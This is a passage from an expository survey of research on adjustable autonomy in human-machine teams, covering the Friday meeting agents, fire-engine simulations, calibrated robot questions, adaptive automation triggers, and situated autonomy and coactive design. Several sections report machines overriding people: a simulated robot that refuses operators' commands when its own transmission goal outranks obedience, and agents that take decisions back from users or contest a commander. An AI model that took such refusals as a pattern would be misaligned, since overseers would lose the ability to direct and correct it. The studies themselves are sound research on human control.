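Scerri and colleagues put the model into practice with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The method lists the possible situations and computes the best action in each. A single meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as where the user was, how much time remained and whether Friday had already postponed the meeting. Friday could therefore change its strategy as the user walked from the office to the meeting room.

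The researchers estimated the value of several strategies. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and later taking back control scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding alone (both 14.6), because the participant was unlikely to answer before the delay became too harmful.

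Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. The agents also auctioned presentation slots for the group. They settled five of the seven auctions, and a person settled the other two, one of which involved a first-time visitor.

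According to the researchers, the agents never repeated the four earlier failures, and the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built the system and were among its users, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. They also acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to show whether the agents' choices were optimal.

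Some users also adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, in case their Friday agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They kept control of the outcome by acting before the agent's rule took effect, which was not how the designers meant to give users a say.

In further tests, the researchers varied the penalties in the model and counted the situations in which Friday would ask. It asked most often when the penalty for delay was moderate. When the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was very small, Friday could decide alone because its mistakes did little harm. When the penalty was very large, Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor, because a slow answer could do too much harm. An observer who saw only that Friday had stopped asking could not tell which reason applied.

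The pattern also appears outside meetings. The researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different skills and response times. When delay did very little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait. When delay did a great deal of harm, the best plan was usually to give the most capable decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then take control back. Between these extremes, the plans were longer and more varied. Overall, 70% of the best plans transferred control more than once.

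### Fire engines and fallible operators

The Electric Elves model accounts for human mistakes by including the quality of the person's decision, but in the deployed system the researchers assumed that any answer a user gave was correct. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a user will be late for a meeting, but less reasonable when one person is directing several vehicles in a disaster.

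Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), tested this with DEFACTO, a simulation in which fires spread through a city and software agents control the fire engines. Three volunteers acted as incident commander. Each tried three ways of sharing the job of assigning engines to fires:

- The person made all the assignments.
- Each agent acted individually and passed the person any task it could not perform immediately.
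- The whole team of agents tried to deal with a task first and passed it on only if none of them could.

The volunteers worked with 4, 6 or 10 engines and did every combination three times. Each person completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, plus two hours of practice. The researchers compared the number of buildings saved in these runs with the number saved by a fully autonomous team.

With four engines, the arrangements that involved a person did better than the autonomous team, which saved 50 buildings. With ten, the autonomous team did better than two of the three volunteers did in any arrangement. Adding engines always helped the autonomous team. But two of the volunteers did worse with six engines than with four in both arrangements where they shared the work with the agents, though their results recovered at ten.

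Schurr and colleagues propose that one person can effectively direct only a limited number of engines and takes longer to decide than the agents do. This explains why the benefit of a human commander levels off as the team grows, while the autonomous team keeps improving. It does not explain the dip at six engines, which they leave for future work. Each average is based on three volunteers and three runs, so the dip could also be chance. The study is still enough to refute an earlier conclusion by some of the same researchers that human involvement always helps an agent team.

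They suggest testing how well a commander does with a small team and using the result to choose the arrangement for a larger one. That would probably save more simulated buildings. A score from an earlier test would then determine how much say the commander had, much as the operator profiles in Fong's system determined who saw which question.

A person's decision quality can also vary. In a separate test, Schurr and colleagues asked 20 people to assign fire engines using a flat map, then showed them the same scene in three dimensions, and 90% changed their assignment. The researchers do not report whether the new assignments were better, and people may reconsider just because someone has asked them again. But if the display can change so many decisions, a model's single score for an operator's decision quality partly reflects the display.

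A later system, *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), let the agents dispute the commander's decision and try to resolve the disagreement before anyone acted on it. It also treated time as continuous, since a plan that works in coarse steps can miss an opportunity that lasts only seconds. In the paper's example, the agents decide in about half a second on average and the human in about three seconds. As in the worked example, but on a much shorter timescale, a human who has control keeps it until close to the deadline. With 3.6 seconds left, the agents take over to make a quicker decision of lower average quality.

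They then ran the system in the disaster simulation with six fire engines and 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. The human had made a decision that the agents believed would harm the team, and the agents were right to object half the time. On average over 50 runs, the RIAACT policy saved more buildings than always accepting the human's decision or always rejecting it.

The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. In the slowest case, resolution took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, which left only about a 5% chance of finishing in time. The advantage was then small but still statistically significant. When time is too short to resolve a disagreement, the best policy can be to carry out the human's decision despite the agents' doubts. A short deadline can therefore leave too little time for agents to contest a human's decision, as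 well as too little time for the human to make one.

This experiment used a simulated human whose response times and reliability followed the researchers' assumptions, so a run could be repeated many times. The results show that the policy works for an operator who behaves like the model, but they are not evidence about how well a real commander decides with a few seconds left.

### Calibrated questions

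All these rules share RockFinder's weakness, because a machine that overestimates its accuracy asks for help too rarely. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) dealt with this problem for robots that use a large language model to plan their actions. Its method, KnowNo, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to turn the model's confidence into a rule for when to ask.

The designers first collect example situations for which they know the right next step, and record the planner's confidence in that step. They then choose a cut-off that the right step would usually have reached. For instance, with 99 examples and a target of keeping the right step 90% of the time, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest recorded confidence. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a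 person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to fetch the cup, and the table has a blue cup and a white one. If only "fetch the blue cup" passes the cut-off, the robot fetches the blue cup. If "fetch the white cup" also passes, the robot asks which one the person meant. The planner's confidence values do not have to be accurate probabilities, because the cut-off is based on how the planner scored the right answers in the examples.

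The guarantee is that the remaining options include the right one at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate the designers have chosen. It holds if new situations come from the same mix as the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens has no such guarantee in a workshop. The guarantee extends to the finished task only if a person also gives faithful help whenever the robot needs it. KnowNo's calibration did not account for errors in the robot's perception or movements, though its developers hoped to include these later.

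In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen rate of task completion with 10–24% less human help than methods without a formal guarantee. The language models of 2023 are out of date, but the logic of the cut-off does not depend on a particular model. A planner that is better at telling right options from wrong ones will usually leave fewer options in the set, so it will ask for help less often at the same target completion rate.

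The 90% is an average over all situations. If the robot acts alone in half of them, all the failures could fall in that half, and the robot would then be wrong in up to 20% of the cases in which it didn't ask. Provided the examples included similar situations, calibration limits how often errors like the overlooked meteorite happen overall, but it doesn't eliminate them.

The requirement for faithful help is also hard to meet. Picard stopped answering Fong's robot when he was tired of its questions, and Friday's users often failed to reply in time. Either lapse would break the guarantee for the finished task. The guarantee includes no penalty for waiting, so a designer who adds a time-out to such a robot has to decide separately what it should do when it has two plausible options and no answer.

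### Decision quality and the right to decide

In the expected-utility model, the machine consults a person because the person is likely to make a better decision. But some decisions belong to a person for other reasons. Tambe was entitled to refuse to give a presentation, even if Friday could predict more accurately than he could whether he would do it well. A model that counts only quality and delay cannot represent that entitlement. As the machine improves, the difference in quality shrinks, so under this model the machine has less reason to ask.

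A designer could try to repair the model by giving extra credit to any decision the person makes. In the worked example, a credit of 5 raises the value of the person's decision to 15, the difference to 11, and the value of waiting to 2.2 a minute. With the steeper wait cost, the agent then takes over after 2.2 minutes instead of 1.2, and the person answers in time in 36% of cases instead of 21%. That is an improvement, but the person's right to decide is still weak, because the agent takes over first in the other 64%. The same problem remains with any finite credit, because a high enough wait cost will outweigh it.

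Scerri and colleagues also gave users a stronger form of control, which they call safety constraints. A user could fill in a simple form to forbid Friday from taking certain actions or entering certain situations, or to require it to do so. Some users forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others reserved decisions for themselves, for example by forbidding Friday from acting alone when they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

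Constraints take priority over expected utility. When Friday compares two plans, it first checks whether either breaks a prohibition, then which satisfies more requirements, and only then which has higher expected utility. No penalty for waiting, however large, can outweigh a prohibition. The researchers prove that Friday will choose a plan certain to respect the prohibitions whenever one exists. If the constraints rule out every action in some situation, Friday treats that situation as forbidden and avoids any step that might lead there.

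This partly answers the objection. The researchers introduced constraints mainly because people may know more than the designers about how well and how quickly they decide. A user who reserves a decision for that reason is correcting the model's estimates. Users can also use the same form to reserve a decision because it is theirs to make, and the software doesn't need to distinguish between the two reasons. But like FlexBE's built-in checks, constraints cover only situations that someone has foreseen and the software can recognise. All the users together produced only ten distinct constraints. Applying all ten ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations and still left Friday with an average of more than two permitted actions in each remaining situation.

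Constraints also bring back the problem that led to the time-out. If a user forbids Friday to act alone and then doesn't answer, their colleagues are left waiting in the meeting room again. The wait cost represents the colleagues' interest in the decision, but the prohibition overrides it. Scerri and colleagues suggest that where an action is reversible, the agent could make the decision and let the user undo it. Friday could then postpone the meeting and let the user restore the original time on arrival, but this wouldn't work if the others had already gone back to their desks.

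## Adaptive and adaptable autonomy: who changes the machine's level of autonomy

The Friday agents decided for each meeting whether to ask their user. Many other systems change the level of automation for a whole kind of work and keep the new level until the next change. For example, a drone operator might identify every target by hand for twenty minutes and then have software do it for the next ten. The person or system that makes that change decides whether the operator or the software identifies all the targets in those ten minutes.

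Under adaptive autonomy the system changes its own level of autonomy, and under adaptable autonomy the operator changes it. The National Academies define adaptable automation as automation that a person can activate, or whose level a person can modify, while the system is running. An aircraft's autopilot meets this definition, and *What to Automate* (2013) uses it as an example. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, instead classify it as static automation, because it does a fixed amount of the work whenever it is on. Under both classifications, the pilot decides when to use it.

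A system that suggests a change and waits for the operator's consent is harder to classify, because the system starts the change but the operator authorises it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that some papers use "adaptable" when the automated component did not start the change, so under that usage this system would presumably be adaptive. The operator's authorisation matters more for human control than who proposed the change.

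### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to change its level. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four basic triggers, which designers can also combine:

- **Critical events:** an aircraft might activate all its defences when an enemy weapon suddenly appears. The designers must have foreseen the event, and the rule ignores how the crew is coping.
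- **Operator performance:** the system helps when the operator starts to miss things or respond slowly. It can tell a struggling operator from one who is managing, but only after the performance has dropped.
- **Physiological signs:** the system estimates workload from the heart's activity, brain waves or eye movements.
- **A model of the operator:** the system helps at the point in the mission where the model predicts that people will do badly. It treats all operators alike.

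Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish what triggers a change in autonomy from how the system then changes its behaviour. The distinction is useful because a system may correctly detect that the operator is overloaded, but respond by taking away the task the operator most needed to keep. Three of the four triggers are based on the operator's actual or predicted condition and don't measure how much depends on the operator's decision. The fourth, a critical event, can reflect the stakes, but only if the designers listed that event.

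### One cycle of an adaptive controller

Suppose software scores a drone operator's workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds, using eye movements and the time taken to answer radio messages. If the score is above 70, the software takes over target identification. If it is below 70, the operator does it. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

The mission gets busy and the operator's score reaches 80. The software takes over the targets, which relieves the operator, and the next score is 55. Because that is below 70, the software gives the targets back. Ten seconds later the score is 80 again and the software takes them back over. Control of the targets switches every ten seconds, even though the mission is no busier or quieter than before.

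The controller oscillates because its help lowers the score it uses to decide whether help is needed. The usual remedy is to have one threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. Let L be the workload without help and r the relief that help provides. The software switches on when L is above the upper threshold, and off when L − r is below the lower one. At a steady workload, it will keep switching if both conditions hold:

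upper threshold < L < lower threshold + r

No value of L satisfies this if the gap between the thresholds is at least r. In the example r is 25, so the lower threshold should be 45 or less. With a lower threshold of 60, the task would still go back and forth whenever L was between 70 and 85.

The relief varies between people and from minute to minute, so a cautious designer will leave a wide gap between the thresholds. But if the lower threshold is 20, the operator gets the targets back only when L falls below 45. An operator whose workload settles at 60 after the rush never gets the task back, despite having identified targets without help before it. The wide gap stops the controller from oscillating, but it also lets a brief surge move those decisions to the machine for the rest of the mission.

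Averaging the scores also reduces needless switching, but it makes the software slower to help. If the software averages the last six scores and the operator's score jumps from 50 to 90, the average doesn't pass 70 until the fourth high score. By then the operator may have been overloaded for 40 seconds.

### How much to automate, and for how long

The simplest trigger for changing the level of autonomy is elapsed time. In Kaber and Endsley (2004), *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, people controlled a changing situation on a computer while also monitoring a secondary display. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and control was otherwise manual. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. A dissertation that appears to report the same experiment,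 *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, lists thirty participants.

The level of automation mattered most for the main task. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening and what comes next) but didn't improve performance or reduce workload. How long the automation ran mattered most for perceived workload and the secondary task. When it ran for longer, people had more attention left for monitoring the other display.

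The low level gave the best performance overall, but not at the longest duration, which otherwise produced the best results. A designer therefore can't find the best combination by choosing the level and the duration separately. The switching apparently followed a schedule, so the experiment gives little evidence about sensing when a person needs help, and it counts as adaptive only under the National Academies' broader definition.

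### Help when performance falls

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested a trigger based on the operator's performance. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each ran twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions, supervising one drone and one ground vehicle. The drone picked up 20 possible targets, and the operator had six seconds to label each as "enemy" or "unknown". The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for instructions. Radio messages arrived throughout, and the operator had to respond to their own call sign and answer questions about the mission.

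Eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved without warning, and operators pressed the space bar if they noticed. The researchers used these responses both to measure awareness and to decide whether to turn on automation in the adaptive condition. If an operator had noticed fewer than two of the first four changes by halfway through an adaptive mission, the software turned on a target recognition system that identified the drone's targets for the rest of the mission. The same system came on halfway through for everyone in the static condition and never came on in the manual condition.

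The second halves of the missions compared as follows, except that operators rated their workload for the whole mission:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped people with their remaining work. Adaptive automation also did significantly better than static automation on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this advantage to helping each person only when they need it.

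Better targeting can account for very little of this advantage, because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions operators got the same help at the same moment as in the static missions. When the radio task was hard, every operator fell below the threshold, so the software turned on for everyone, just as in the static condition. When the task was easy, the software stayed off for three people in the first round and one in the second. The statistical results were the same when the researchers left out the people who had received no help. The advantage may be due to chance, or participants may have expected something different in the two conditions.

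Four map changes are also too few to measure reliably how often an operator notices them. An operator who notices half of all changes on average has a 31% chance of noticing none or only one of four, and would then get help because of bad luck. One who notices a quarter on average has a 26% chance of noticing at least two, and would then miss out on help.

The software checked only once and never switched back, so it could not oscillate. But operators noticed an average of 57.8% of changes with help, above the 50% threshold, and 22.6% without it. If the software had kept checking against the same threshold, it would probably have withdrawn the help from many operators because the help had raised them above the threshold, and soon had to restore it.

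### Changes made by the operator

Neither experiment let operators change the level themselves. A third experiment compared adaptive and adaptable automation under stress. Thirty-six people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated process control task, then worked on it for four hours, in noise and in quiet. Critical events triggered changes in the level of automation for one group, and the operator's performance triggered them for another. The third group chose the level themselves.

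No group performed clearly better than the others, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 36 people in three groups. People who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. One plausible reason is that they knew a mistake could lose them a task, so they worried about how the machine was assessing their performance as well as about the process.

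A companion experiment with sixty people compared three ways of letting operators choose the level of automation. Some were free to change it, some were prompted to consider changing it, and some had to make a choice. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy, and forced choice had a marginal advantage. These operators could evidently recognise that they needed help and ask for it. However, the noise was part of a four-hour session, which gave them much more time to adjust settings than a sudden emergency would.

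### A robot that refuses commands

The machine can also take over more of the decisions because time is running out, whatever the operator's condition. Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested this in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009) with ten students who believed the simulated robot they were directing was a real one in another room. Each student played the leader of a team on another planet. The students looked for boxes representing rocks and solved a multiplication problem inside each, while directing the robot by voice towards a place with a good signal, from which it had to send their results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes, and the team failed if the robot had not sent the results by then.

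In the autonomous condition, the robot's goals were to obey commands, to find a place to transmit from and to transmit. It ranked them by priority, which was importance multiplied by urgency. Obeying had an importance of 1,200 and a constant urgency of 0.5, which gave it a priority of 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1,600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds. The robot began looking for a signal by itself after 150 seconds. After about 195 seconds, the priority of transmitting passed 600, and the robot would then start transmitting without an order. If a command conflicted with what it was doing, it refused and gave a reason, for example that it could not stop because it was trying to find a place to transmit from.

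Each student did three runs in this condition and three in which the robot always waited for commands. The autonomous robot got the results out in 2.6 of three runs on average, compared with 0.8 for the robot that waited. The students gave the autonomous robot fewer commands (54 instead of 80). They finished the same number of multiplication problems in both conditions and got slightly more right with the autonomous robot, but that difference was not statistically significant.

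Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot a command that it refused. Yet the students rated the autonomous and obedient robots about equally on whether they had appeared to disobey, at 4.6 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale. They also rated the autonomous robot as more of a team member. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people accept this kind of autonomy when it serves the team.

The robot was right every time it mattered, because the rules of the task put transmitting on time above everything else. The researchers left the study of robots whose decisions harm the team to future work. If people rate a robot that refuses their commands as just as obedient as one that carries them out, asking them afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they were in control.

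### The case for each

The argument for adaptive autonomy starts with the work of choosing a level. Vogl and colleagues point out that adaptable automation gives pilots an extra task, which can intrude when they are already overloaded. An operator who has lost track of the situation may not realise that they need help. A pilot who loses consciousness cannot ask for it, so waiting for them to change the level does not preserve anyone's authority.

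Practical experience with adaptive automation is limited, at least in aviation. Vogl and colleagues found 133 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023, but only 13 applied it. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do.

The argument for adaptable autonomy is that the operator should have authority over who makes the next decision. A machine that takes over by its own judgement makes that choice itself, when the operator is least able to object. People set the threshold for the takeover in advance, but they are usually the designers, and they set it without knowing which decision will be pending when the score crosses it. *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) sides with the operator, and its title places adaptable automation at the "forefront of human-automation teaming".

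To address the extra work that adaptable autonomy creates for the operator, Miller and Parasuraman proposed **delegation interfaces**, through which an operator hands over work much as a manager instructs an experienced subordinate. One version is the playbook, a set of plays that the National Academies describe as templates of behaviour for automation that are known to achieve particular goals. The operator picks a play and adapts it, which takes less effort than programming every step but gives more control than stating only the goal. A drone operator might call "search this road, but bring me every vehicle you find". The operator then delegates the search but still identifies the vehicles, without having to think about levels of automation.

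Parasuraman contributed to both approaches, and they are less opposed than their names suggest. A play can include instructions for when the machine should do more. But the play has to be defined in advance, and calling it takes some attention. Giving operators more choice does not always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied operators who could choose how much information an automated aid gave about itself. They found that more information helped people use the aid accurately, but that letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting. The operators controlled the information and not the level of automation, so this is only indirect evidence about the dispute.

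### When workload and the serious decision arrive together

Both approaches are easier to defend when the operator is busy with routine work than when workload jumps because something serious has happened. Suppose the drone operator's ground vehicle stops at a ditch and a radio call comes in, just as the drone finds a vehicle that could be a missile launcher or an ambulance. The operator has 30 seconds to label it before the drone passes out of range, and other people will act on the label.

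With the simple controller described above, the workload score jumps past 70, and within ten seconds the software takes over target identification and labels the vehicle. The operator now has time for the ditch and the radio, and reports a lower workload. But the software has made the most serious of the three decisions, and the difficulty of that decision helped push the score over the threshold. With the averaging controller, the software may not take over until ten seconds after the drone has passed.

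If the system is adaptable, the operator keeps full authority over the label but may not have time to choose it well. To get help, they must stop looking at the vehicle, decide which work to hand over and change the setting. If that takes ten seconds, they have lost a third of the time available. If they don't think to get help, they have to deal with the ditch, the radio and the vehicle at once. Either way, they may end up guessing the label.

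A better arrangement would use an adaptive trigger but let the operator decide before the mission which tasks the machine may take over. The operator could tell it that when they are overloaded, it should answer the radio and leave the ground vehicle parked, but never label a target. When the score jumps, the machine takes the routine work immediately and the operator has nearly the whole 30 seconds for the vehicle. Like the constraints that Friday's users set, this works only for situations the software can recognise, so the operator could keep target labelling for themselves but not "anything serious".

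Which tasks the machine takes over therefore matters at least as much as who changes its level of autonomy. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser's system labelled possible enemies and left the operator to acknowledge radio calls. This was a sensible way to measure how automation affects workload, and participants had instructions to monitor the software's results. But when the decisions are real, the operator should label possible enemies and the machine should acknowledge radio calls.

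### Which outcomes the experiments measured

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how well the team performed, how much the operator knew and how hard the work felt. The process control experiment also recorded how actively people managed the system, which comes closer to authority, and Schermerhorn and Scheutz recorded refused commands. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a conference paper that combines 35 studies of adaptive automation from 2000 onwards, sorts their outcomes into task performance, safety, workload, trust and learning. None of these covers whether operators kept the decisions they were supposed to have. Johnson codes "authority" only as a feature of the design, meaning whether the system, the operator or both could change the level.

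Researchers could measure this without much extra equipment. They could count how often the level of autonomy changed against the operator's wishes, and record whether the operator could reverse the change before the next decision, who made each serious decision, and whether the operator corrected the machine when it was wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues analysed target identification only for the first half of each mission, because the software did that task in the second half of the automated missions. Their results therefore show that operators noticed more icons moving on the map once the software had taken over, but not whether they still checked which targets it had labelled as enemies.

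## Situated autonomy: autonomy relative to an agent, a situation and a goal

A drone that may answer the radio on its own but may never label a target does not have one level of autonomy. It has a different one for each job. Henry Hexmoor built a definition on this point. In *Situated Autonomy* (2001), he treats autonomy as something an agent (any program or machine that acts) works out from moment to moment as it selects its next action. His definition is a mapping:

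autonomy: (agent, situation, goal) → stance towards the goal

The stance then shapes what the agent does. Hexmoor lists these possibilities:

- abandon the goal
- make it entirely the agent's own
- make it a goal for another agent
- collaborate on it with others, with some level of responsibility
- take some responsibility for it, but less than all

At a finer level, the stance also includes a degree of autonomy. In *A Cognitive Model of Situated Autonomy*, Hexmoor (2001) derives this degree from what he calls the cognitive ingredients of autonomy. "Responsibility" here means the amount of effort the agent will spend on seeing that someone achieves the goal, not accountability for the result.

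### One leak on two nights

Suppose a robot with an arm patrols a chemical plant at night, while an operator in the control room looks after several such robots. On Monday the robot finds water dripping from a pipe joint, which gives it the goal of stopping the leak. The pipe supplies a washing station that nobody is using. The robot adopts the goal, closes the valve and logs what it did.

On Tuesday the same joint drips again, but the day shift has rerouted the pipe to cool a reactor. Although the robot could turn the valve as easily as before, closing it might overheat the reactor, and leaving it open might flood an electrical cabinet. The robot now shares the goal with the operator. It points its camera at the joint, measures how fast the water is spreading and asks the operator whether to close the valve.

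The agent and the goal are the same on both nights, and only the situation differs. A robot without an arm would have had to give the goal to someone else on Monday too. Either robot could abandon the goal if a maintenance crew were already at the valve.

Hexmoor's notion of responsibility matters once the robot has asked the operator for approval. A robot that spends no further effort on the leak goes back to its patrol, and the water keeps running if the operator misses the message. A robot that keeps some responsibility calls again and then tries the shift supervisor. A designer who specifies only that the robot needs approval has not decided which of these it should do.

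The definition is less helpful about control, because the agent's own software works out the stance. If the plant's records still show the pipe on the washing circuit, the robot treats Tuesday like Monday, closes the valve and leaves the operator to find out from the log. The operator gets no decision to make, although the robot's choice of stance was the most important decision of the night.

### Autonomous from whom, and for what

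Hexmoor drew on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from something or someone. His later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), adds a context and a goal, so that X is autonomous from Y, in a context, for realising a particular goal. The statement "the robot is autonomous" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "the robot is taller".

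The opposite of autonomy in this sense is dependence. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) relate both to the resources a goal requires. An agent that lacks one of these depends on whoever can supply it. On Tuesday the robot is autonomous from the operator in turning the valve, but it depends on the operator to tell it what the reactor needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that belonging to a group can both limit and increase an agent's autonomy. Having to report to the control room restricts the robot, but the control room's production schedule lets it deal with leaks it would otherwise have to leave alone.

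Castelfranchi also separates **executive autonomy**, which is freedom in how to achieve a goal, from **motivational autonomy**, which is having goals of one's own. The plant robot pursues its goal alone, but its owners gave it that goal. So an agent that makes a goal "entirely personal", in Hexmoor's phrase, does not necessarily have motivational autonomy.

An agent can also adopt a goal because it believes that somebody else has it. On Castelfranchi's account, it then keeps the goal only as long as it believes this, which is useful for human control. If a robot is trying to stop the leak only because it believes the operator wants that, it no longer has a reason to continue once the operator says to leave the leak alone. If stopping leaks were a built-in goal, the designers would need a separate rule to make the robot give up. This protection fails when the robot's record of what the operator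 wants is out of date.

An agent can also be wrong about its dependence on others. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) defines objective dependence as one agent lacking the power to do a task that another has the power to do, in a given context and at a given time, whether or not either agent knows it. Agents act on believed dependence, which is the dependence they think exists. The RockFinder software that ignored a grey meteorite objectively depended on its operator to recognise the find, but it did not represent that dependence, so it sent no question. An operator can make the opposite mistake by relying on the robot to report every leak when its camera cannot see behind the cabinets.

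### What a machine can do, may do and must do

Dependence describes what a robot needs from people, but not what they allow it to do. In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two corresponding everyday senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can manage a task unaided, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. Bradshaw had earlier called these the descriptive and prescriptive dimensions of autonomy, and argued that both should be measured for a specific task and situation.

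Outside control can take the form of permissions and of obligations, so for any action a designer can ask what the machine can do, what it may do and what it must do. For the plant robot, the answers might be these:

| Action | Can | May | Must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk the patrol route | Yes | Yes | Every two hours |
| Close the valve while the pipe feeds the washing station | Yes | Yes | Log it afterwards |
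| Close the valve while the pipe cools the reactor | Yes | Only on the operator's command | Film the joint and keep calling until someone answers |
| Start the floor pump | Yes | Yes | When water comes within a metre of the cabinet |

Bradshaw's group developed software called KAoS that stores such permissions and obligations as written policies, separate from the program that drives the machine. One kind of policy permits or forbids an action, and another requires an action or waives the requirement. People can therefore change what a robot may do while it is working, without rewriting its program. A policy can also include a condition, such as "While the reactor is above 60 °C, do not close the cooling valve without the operator's command." This restriction applies automatically when the reactor heats up past that temperature and lifts when it cools.

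This reserves the major decision for a human command and leaves the rest of the robot's autonomy unchanged. The robot still walks its route, closes the valve on the washing circuit and starts the pump by itself. A FlexBE supervisor who lowers the robot's overall autonomy level to take back one decision may receive confirmation requests for many others.

Designers have to look at the columns together. If a robot may do something that it can't do reliably, the permission is a hazard. If it must call the operator but has no radio signal, it can't fulfil the obligation. Reserving a decision for the operator also depends a good deal on the obligations. If the robot were only forbidden to close the valve, it could do nothing all night without breaking a rule. The duties to call and to start the pump give the operator a better chance of deciding before the cabinet floods.

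The designers must also choose whose command counts. The 2022 paper on dependence networks distinguishes goals for which an agent needs any one of several others from goals for which it needs all of them. Suppose the operator and the shift supervisor each answer in time in 80% of cases, independently of each other. The robot then gets its answer in time in 96% of cases if either can give the command, but in only 64% if both must give it. Requiring both guards better against a careless order, but makes it more likely that the water will determine the outcome before the robot gets its answer.

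Policies can fail in the same way as the constraints on the Friday agents. A broken thermometer that reads 20 °C would release the robot from the rule about the cooling valve. The designers can treat a missing reading as if the reactor were hot, but that does not help with a reading that is wrong but plausible.

### Coactive design

Even if a policy guarantees that the robot waits for a command, the operator may not be able to give a sensible one. **Coactive design** addresses this by starting from how the operator and robot depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues borrow the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's observation that a musician plays the same piece differently in a duet than in a solo. They argue that a designer likewise cannot build a robot for solo work and add the teamwork afterwards. For example, if an operator is to help with navigation, the navigation software must be able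 to accept guidance.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard from soft dependencies. A robot has a hard dependency on a room's only door, but a soft dependency on each door if there are two. Soft dependencies also include information that nobody strictly needs but that may change what the other party does, such as "I'm running late" or "it has started to rain". They think designers have neglected soft dependencies. They add that every dependency creates a need for monitoring. For example, someone waiting for a lift has to watch the doors, or listen for the bell if someone has installed one.

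In later work, the group reduced the requirements to observability, predictability and directability: each party should be able to observe the other's relevant state, predict what it will do and direct it where necessary. They also developed a table for finding out where a task calls for this. A much simplified version for Tuesday's leak looks like this:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design has to provide |
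|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the leak | Detects water, but may mistake condensation for a leak | Can usually tell from a picture | A picture, and a way to point the camera elsewhere |
| Decide whether to close the valve | Measures the leak, but lacks the production schedule | Has the schedule, but cannot see the leak | The leak rate, the time until water reaches the cabinet, and a way to give the command |
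| Turn the valve | Can turn it, but its grip sometimes slips | Cannot turn it from the control room, but can spot a slip | The planned number of turns, live progress, and a way to stop the robot halfway |

The decision in the middle row involves hard dependencies in both directions, because the robot needs the operator's authority and the operator would be guessing without the robot's measurements. Recognising the leak involves only a soft dependency, since the robot can usually manage alone, but a picture at that step could prevent a needless shutdown. The last row matters for control even after the operator has decided, because an operator who can stop the valve halfway can correct their own mistake as well as the robot's.

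The requirements apply to the operator too. If the robot can detect that nobody has opened its message, it can call the supervisor sooner. If the operator can reply "wait two minutes, I'm asking the reactor crew", the robot does not have to infer the reason for the delay. Fong's system supported this to a small extent by letting operators signal when they were free. Johnson and colleagues regard collaborative control as a first step towards coactive design, in which robots also assist people.

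The evidence for the method is thin. In a pilot study, Johnson and colleagues watched twelve people, in teams of two to eight, fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in, but all could talk freely. Reports of where blocks were and how a delivery was going typically made up about 60% of the talk, although players could have finished the task without sharing block locations. These reports became more prominent as the required order grew more complex. This supports the claim that soft dependencies are common in teamwork. But the teams contained no robots, and people may also talk a lot about things that do not help them. Johnson and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions from the study.

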